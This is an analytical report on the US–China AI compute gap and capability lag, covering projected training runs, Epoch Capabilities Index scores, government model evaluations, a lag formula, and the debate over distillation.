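Comparing spending is another way to check the forecast, and it doesn't require guessing the size of American models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on the final runs for its models in one year, compared with $32 million at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, and $27 million at Z.ai. OpenAI therefore spent 15 to 18 times as much as either company. Both Chinese companies are small, so the ratio to DeepSeek or ByteDance could be quite different. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

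### The runs projected in AI 2027

The compute forecast for *AI 2027* has American runs growing even faster. Dean projected a series of training runs for the leading American company, with fictional names:

| Projected run | Training period | Projected compute (FLOP) | Closest real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1 × 10^27 | Grok 4, July 2025: 5 × 10^26 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | Mythos 5, 2026: 1.3 × 10^27 (guessed, pre-training only) |
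| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | Not yet due |

He got these totals by multiplying the world's compute by the company's share and by the fraction of that share it would use for training. For Agent-1, that is 18 million H100e × 9% × 40%, or about 650,000 H100e. Those chips perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months at 30% of their 16-bit peak.

Agent-1's total includes post-training, so it isn't directly comparable with Nesov's guess. Dean expected pre-training to take half of the leading company's training compute in 2025, which would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP for Agent-1. Mythos 5 is about two-thirds of that, and Grok 4 is half the size of Agent-0. The projections were therefore too high for the runs that should have finished by now, but by a factor of two or three at most. Nesov's guess could easily be wrong by as much.

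The forecast for Agent-2 looks more doubtful. Using 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year would take about 2.1 million H100e running continuously at 30% of peak speed. Colossus 2, the largest American site, had only 1.11 million in November 2026, so the company would have to combine several sites or train for much longer. Nesov expects the first pre-training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. But Dean's figure again includes post-training, which he expected to take 60% of training compute in 2026, so his forecast requires only about 8 × 10^27 FLOP of pre-training by March 2027.

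The world's supply of chips grew faster than Dean forecast, but he probably overestimated how much of it a company would put into one model. His 40% covers all of a company's training runs, whereas Denain and Wu find that the final runs for OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its research compute spending in 2024. That spending excludes the chips used to serve customers.

### Could Chinese companies have trained larger models?

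China has enough chips for much larger runs than the ones in the table. At 30% of its 16-bit peak, one H100e performs about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. VNET Bayin, the largest known site in China, has 123,000 H100e. It could match V4-Pro's pre-training compute in about three days and pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, if one developer had the whole site and could run its chips as efficiently as Nvidia chips.

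No single developer is known to have that much compute to spare. Chinese companies, like American ones, also use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Final runs took 12% of it at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

The quality of the chips also affects how much compute can go to pre-training. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. LongCat-2.0 is an exception, if Meituan's account is right. For most developers, though, the compute available for pre-training is probably well below the national total.

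Nesov adds that a model has to be affordable to run. Chinese developers design for older servers, whose closely linked chips have enough memory for a model of about 1 trillion total parameters. Their models fill that memory but activate only a small part of those parameters for each token. He thinks the developers do this because they lack the compute to train models with more active parameters, or can't afford to serve them. Either way, the runs stay small because the formula includes only active parameters.

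According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot thinks Chinese and other open developers have neglected pre-training in favour of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and will fall further behind the best closed models if they continue. Moonshot's K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro.

In August 2026 The Next Web reported that ByteDance was in the early stages of pre-training a larger model, with roughly 10 trillion parameters. Pre-training can take three to six months. If the share of active parameters is the same as in K3, about 370 billion are active. Training the model on 33 trillion tokens would then take 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and training it on 45 trillion would make it the first known Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP. ByteDance could complete the 33-trillion-token run in 100 days with about 28,000 H100e, far fewer than it probably rents in Malaysia.

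Even a Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP would come about two years after Grok 3 and be a thirteenth of the size Nesov guessed for Mythos 5. It would still narrow the gap considerably if American companies released nothing larger in the meantime.

### Gaps in the training-compute data

Leading American developers usually don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training data. For its January 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. Leaving these estimates out barely changed the trends. But the method assumes a stable relationship between compute and scores, which better training techniques can change.

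The same method could overestimate the size of closed Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones in ability by an average of seven months since 2023. If a Chinese developer matches an American model's score with a tenth of the compute, an estimate based on the score will be about ten times too large.

Epoch AI may also miss some Chinese models. It acknowledged that its coverage might be worse for China, though it thought the problem was limited near the frontier. To find runs above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched two Chinese leaderboards for models that scored better than ones known to be just below that level. This search would miss models that used a lot of compute but performed badly, and models that developers kept for internal use. Poleg's national shares include only models with a numerical compute estimate, so a company can lower its country's share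 by disclosing less.

The formula, when applied to pre-training tokens, leaves out all later training. For recent models, the largest omission is reinforcement learning. To make V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Moonshot trained nine such expert models for K3 to learn from, and created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model could practise and be tested.

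The missing post-training compute could be substantial. If post-training took 60% of V4-Pro's total, as Dean expected for the leading American company in 2026, the whole model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, clearly above 10^25. DeepSeek may have used much less. The effect on the gap depends on whether Chinese and American companies put similar shares of their compute into post-training. *On Kimi K3* says that K3 is closer to American models in post-training than in pre-training, but attributes some of that to Moonshot's use of Claude's outputs, which saves compute.

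FLOP totals also understate reinforcement learning's use of hardware. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and considerably less in reinforcement learning, where they spend most of their time generating answers. A cluster that switches from pre-training to reinforcement learning may therefore perform less than half as many FLOP per hour and still cost as much to run.

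## Did the compute gap become a capability gap?

Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, usually by months, but the lag has not followed the compute gap. Since 2023, the first Chinese model to reach a given level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has done so an average of seven months after a US model. Kimi K3 reduced the lag to about five months in July 2026. On other measures, K3 is only weeks behind, but those measures give more weight to the kinds of task K3 does best.

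### Forecasts of the lag

In the April 2025 article that RAND reprinted, Heim wrote that China would "likely match" American model capabilities that year, despite having far less compute. *AI 2027*, published the same month, described China as trailing by three to six months through 2028. Scharre's earlier projection of a two-to-three-year lag remains untested, because it depended on near-perfect enforcement of the export controls.

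### Seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model can be rated without a score on every benchmark, and a high score on an easy benchmark raises its rating very little.

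Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have lagged the frontier by 4 to 14 months.

Much of that variation comes from the timing of releases. The lag shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows daily until the next one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024), so it was one to four months behind. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March and below OpenAI's o3 from April, so it was a little under four months behind.

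No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data for the rest of 2025 scored higher on the index than Qwen3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. By the end of the year, almost nine months had passed since a model first reached the best Chinese score. Heim's forecast was wrong on this measure, and China was further behind in December than when he made it.

These scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 3 points equal about two and a half months of progress. A change of a month or two in the lag could easily be noise.

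The first measurements for 2026 cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By then the leading ones were Chinese. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. But they also found an average gap of 8 points, which they compare to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that improvement, and at 14 points a year it would take about seven, so the four-month estimate is probably at the low end.

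Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) used the first benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score places K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to the best Chinese and US models gave a lag of 6.1 months and showed no sign of converging.

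### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025). Its 2026 evaluations estimated how far behind the Chinese models were in time.

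CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It used a simpler relative of the ECI's method that estimates the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

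Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

CAISI belongs to the same department that administers the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding an American lead. But it chose its benchmarks for the V4 test before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5% to 10%. Epoch AI's average lag falls between CAISI's estimates of six and eight months, although the two organisations use similar statistics and some of the same types of test.

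UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

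### Why some measures showed almost no lag

Many people concluded in July 2026 that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From this result, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

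The published lags for 2026 range from about one month to eight:

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, all fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, cyber | 4 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |

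The two figures for V4 Pro are from the same month, so the choice of tests alone can change the estimated capability gap by half a year.

Some of the disagreement comes from saturated tests, which the best models have almost solved. Two models that both score 97% look equal, however different they are on harder problems. CAISI's scores show how the gap opens up as the tests get harder:

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
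|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | Yes | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |

CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and no better than V4 Pro. This suggests that some of its progress on public coding tests came from preparing for that kind of test.

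Such preparation can't fully explain the gap, because it is just as wide on the security puzzles, which are public. K3 also solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder. Chinese developers may have put more effort into coding and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) than into mathematics or cyberattacks.

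An index's result therefore depends on which benchmarks it includes. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, who regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested agents or vision and none tested cyber skills or advanced mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12.

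The writer also estimated K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score alone, using the usual relationship between the two indexes, and got 158.3. The ECI calculated from K3's actual benchmark results was almost 3 points lower, a difference equal to more than two months of progress. K3 was therefore weaker overall than its agent and coding scores suggested, though the two estimates' error ranges overlap.

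Preference leaderboards rank models by showing users answers from two models and asking which they like better. K3 ranked first on one such board for web-page design, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the scale these boards normally use, a 48-point lead means that voters prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index 2026 found a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard of this type. Votes are better evidence of which answers people like than of ability on problems whose answers most voters couldn't check.

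Percentage gaps in performance also can't be converted into a lag, because a 3% difference can represent a week or a year of progress, depending on how hard the tests are. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the firm's figure was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

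Two estimates of "two to three months" have no stated method. One is from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, in the China Daily article. The other is in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who argues against restricting chip sales.

### American models that were not yet public

Nearly all these measures go by release dates, so they miss models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, and a limited group of organisations got access on 7 April. scaling01 converts Anthropic's published results into an ECI of about 161. By that estimate, Anthropic had had a considerably stronger model for almost five months when K3 came out with an ECI of 155.5.

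Mythos Preview affects estimates of how long China will need to reach the current American level, but not the usual measure of lag, which is the time since American models were as good as K3 is now. If the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 161 around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release and more than 12 months after Anthropic's employees got access to it. The 90% band for that date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

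Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the true lag.

### The best Chinese models of autumn 2026

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot put K3 through more reinforcement learning rather than training a new base model, and this added 11 points in three months.

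新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* reports that Moonshot's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, rose from 13% to 65.7% with K3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 67% for K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot didn't inflate the result. A fivefold gain from the same base model suggests that Moonshot concentrated on this kind of task. The gain may still be real for customers, who use models for similar work, but it is little evidence of progress in mathematics or cyber skills, where K3 was weakest.

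The near-tie lasted 17 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 65 points, 10 more than K3.1 Pro had at launch. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro a lower score, 46 or 47, but a similar gap of 11 or 12 points to the leading closed models. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the ECI, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level, but has not published a score for K3.1 Pro. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro reached the same level as a closed American model 93 days later.

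Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The nine-month figure is a possible lag, not a measured one. EconoTimes reported the next day that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

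The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 160, the level of Fable 5, by March 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so a Chinese model that only just met the deadline would be nine months behind. Nine months is plausible, because long pauses between releases lengthen the lag. Chinese models were also about that far behind at the end of 2025.

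The lag of three to six months given in *AI 2027* has so far been slightly too short. K3's lag fell within that range and GLM-5.2's was at its upper end, but the average lag since 2023 and the lag at the end of 2025 were both longer.

### Did the two gaps move together?

The table shows the compute gap alongside the capability lag on the ECI. The ratios for owned chips compare the five big American companies with all Chinese companies and include only chips bought openly.

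| Date | Owned chips, US to China | Largest known sites, US to China | Best Chinese model | Points behind on the ECI | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 13 | – | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 1 to 4 months |
| End of 2025 | 12 | 5.6 | Qwen3-Max | 9 | Almost 9 months |
| July 2026 | – | About 6 | Kimi K3 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 months |
| November 2026 | 17 (projected for the end of the year) | 9 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 at most | 9 months at most |

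The first ratio for owned chips is rough because it assumes that the five companies' share of the world's compute at the end of 2024 was midway between its early-2024 and end-2025 levels. The July figure for sites compares the largest American site in May with the largest Chinese site in October. The limits in the last row are what the gap would be if K3.1 Pro were no better than K3.

The compute gap and the capability gap did not move together over these dates. During 2025 the ratio of owned chips hardly changed, but the capability lag at least doubled. In the first half of 2026 American companies added compute much faster than Chinese ones, but the lag fell by almost half. The lag in cyber skills also shrank. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months for open models at the start of 2025, and later at four to seven.

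Four dates are too few to rule out a connection, especially when a single release can change the lag by several months. More compute may also take time to have an effect, because a company needs months to train and test a model after switching on a new cluster. Most of the growth in the largest American sites came during 2026, so many of the models trained there may not be out yet.

The American frontier sped up late in the year. It rose from 160 with Fable 5 in June to 174 with Fable 5.2 in November, a normal year's progress in five months. If K3.1 Pro is as good in every area as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, China is about 5 points behind. K3's results in mathematics and cyber tests suggest the real gap is larger.

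## Why does a tenfold compute gap go with a lag of months?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, despite a tenfold compute gap. This is largely because the frontier moves so fast that a tenfold gap represents roughly a year of progress. Chinese developers also save compute by following American ones. Nobody knows how much each factor contributes, because estimates of the pace of progress are so uncertain.

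### A formula for the lag

The calculation uses effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a developer that adopts it gets three times as much effective compute from the same chips.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and the follower always has k times less. The leader was at the follower's present level L years ago, where g^L = k. Taking logarithms gives:

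lag in years = ln k / ln g

In Epoch AI's January 2025 analysis, training compute outside China was growing 4.8-fold a year. If methods never improved, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of ln 10 / ln 4.8 = 1.47 years, or about 18 months. If better methods also triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year, effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year and the lag is about 10 months. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader takes less time to multiply its effective compute by ten.

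The table gives the lag in months for four compute gaps. Six is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese compute use at the end of 2025, 23 is the gap in training runs that Epoch AI's trends implied for January 2027, and 70 is a guess at the compute ratio between Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.

| Yearly gain from better methods | 6-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 23-fold gap | 70-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
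| None | 14 | 18 | 24 | 33 |
| 2 times | 10 | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 times | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 times | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 times | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The lag isn't very sensitive to the size of the gap. At g = 14.4, doubling the gap adds only three months.

Recent spending supports a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year for compute. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Chips have also delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so compute was growing roughly 5 times a year at Anthropic and 4 times at OpenAI.

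The gain from better methods is much harder to estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 to 8 times from families of Llama models, with intervals from 1 to 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three well-known estimates agree closely that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, but questions whether they measure the same thing.

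Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of 7 months, the same as the measured average. The match is only weak support, because the ends of the interval give lags of 12 and 5 months.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute that any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls. At 60 times a year, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of only five months. But using this rate in the formula is partly circular. If a Chinese developer reaches an old American level with little compute by learning from American models, its success raises the measured rate of progress, which then seems to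 explain why it caught up.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats k as constant, but Epoch AI's trends imply that the gap in training-run size was widening by a factor of about 1.66 a year. At g = 14.4, the widening lengthens the lag by only about two months each year. The timing of a single release can change the measured lag by more than that, so a widening compute gap could easily go unnoticed for a year or two.

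A widening gap also means China needs longer to reach today's American level than the usual measure of lag suggests. With a tenfold gap and methods improving threefold a year, China needs 13 months, while the usual measure gives 10.

The formula also assumes that ability depends only on effective compute. The steady rise of the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index is consistent with this, since multiplying effective compute by the same factor each year should add the same number of points each year. But companies with equal compute don't get equal results. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

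Another assumption is that both sides have equally good methods. If the follower's methods are f times as efficient as the leader's, the effective compute gap is k/f. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves this gap unchanged, so better methods can explain a short lag only if they help followers more.

Estimates of software progress often assume this too. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that one of its models was unreliable because it gave every laboratory the same software quality at a given date. He thought the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the model estimated.

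### Research compute and final runs

Most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A follower that can see which ideas succeeded should be able to skip some of this work and put more of its compute into final training runs.

Denain and Wu tested this idea with spending figures for OpenAI in 2024 and for MiniMax and Z.ai in 12-month periods that began later that year. The two Chinese companies disclosed their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

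| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | OpenAI's research spending as a multiple | OpenAI's final-run spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | – | – |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 35 | 15 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 23 | 18 |

MiniMax fits the prediction. Its disadvantage in final runs was less than half its disadvantage in research spending, which would shorten its lag by about four months at g = 14.4. Z.ai's higher share would shorten its lag by only one month.

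Even the MiniMax result is doubtful. A video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of the company's final-run spending. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs is 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove video research from the company's total. Still, with only two Chinese companies and wide error ranges, the accounts give little support to the idea that followers need far fewer experiments.

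The small share of compute that goes to final training runs still helps explain why a country with limited compute can produce a few strong models. In the article that RAND reprinted, Heim argued that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one good model but not have enough for the experiments needed to develop the next one.

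### What followers can copy

Companies can copy each other's advances without espionage, because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, companies publish papers, and competitors who know that something is possible know where to direct their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had used limited public information to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have used about half the compute.

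Reasoning models are a closer parallel. Several laboratories produced their own versions of OpenAI's o1 within months of its release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including its base model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. The method was new and gave large gains for little compute, so a follower would probably take longer to catch up in ordinary times than DeepSeek did with R1.

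Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. American companies can also learn from DeepSeek's papers and published models, and they hire researchers from poorer laboratories.

Epoch AI also doesn't expect laboratories with little compute to invent better methods faster than those with more. Scarcity may encourage them to take risks on ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has made notable advances in attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Leading American companies can also pay more for talent.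 Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger version of this argument. In its model, AI systems as good as the best human researchers make the research workforce a thousand times larger, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because researchers run short of compute for experiments. If that is roughly right, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would do little to offset a tenfold gap in compute. The model is speculative, though, and nobody has observed anything like a thousandfold increase in researchers.

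### Training on American models' outputs

Followers can also use distillation. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant teaching one model to match another's probabilities, but it now covers most training on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation helps followers because the leader has already paid to develop the abilities they copy. Companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

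American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers in 2026 of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

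China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations. In its first reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had trained on Chinese models. In September it called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

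This argument is mostly about whether distillation took place and whether it was legitimate. Its effect on the lag depends on how much compute it saves, which neither government has estimated. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. The Alibaba Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score in graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less in mathematics. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation and other improvements, used about a sixth as many tokens as comparable models.

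A threefold advantage would reduce a tenfold gap to an effective gap of 3.3. With methods improving threefold a year, the lag would fall from 10 months to about 5. Distillation could therefore explain the whole difference between the 10 months the formula predicts and the 7 months Epoch AI measured.

Two practitioners think the effect is smaller. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers mostly use other models' outputs to give a new model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without that starting point, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, but using a model is much cheaper. Beren's own company, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs,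 so he knows the technique well but has an interest in defending it.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher, since Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before K3. Moonshot could still have used Fable in some other way, as Kratsios alleged, or learned from older American models.

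Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from training on rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance has far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, yet other companies have built the Chinese models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. We would expect this if distillation helps a good deal, but ByteDance also has different products and priorities, so this one comparison can't show how large the benefit is.

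### Efficient designs and diminishing returns

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes mixture-of-experts models and efficient attention mechanisms as Chinese responses to limited compute and memory. These designs explain the short lag only if American companies use them less, but DeepSeek has published its methods, so anyone can use them.

Some improvements favour the leader instead, because they help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two such changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute). Developers switched from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, and then found a better balance between model size and training data. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

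An improvement shortens the lag only if it also works in small training runs. If it depends entirely on scale, a follower using the same methods can't match the leader's results until its own runs reach the size of the leader's earlier runs, which still takes 18 months for a tenfold gap in physical compute.

If most software progress depends on scale, a seven-month lag would mean that Chinese developers' methods were about four times as efficient as American ones. But the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, far less than a modern training run, and it leaves out improvements in post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data is a large part of recent progress. Some of those gains probably also occur at small scale, which would shorten the predicted lag.

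Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that compute has diminishing returns for predicting text, so developers with small budgets will eventually approach the leaders' performance. In their model, the frontier developer's spending grows exponentially while the "meek" developer's stays constant, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

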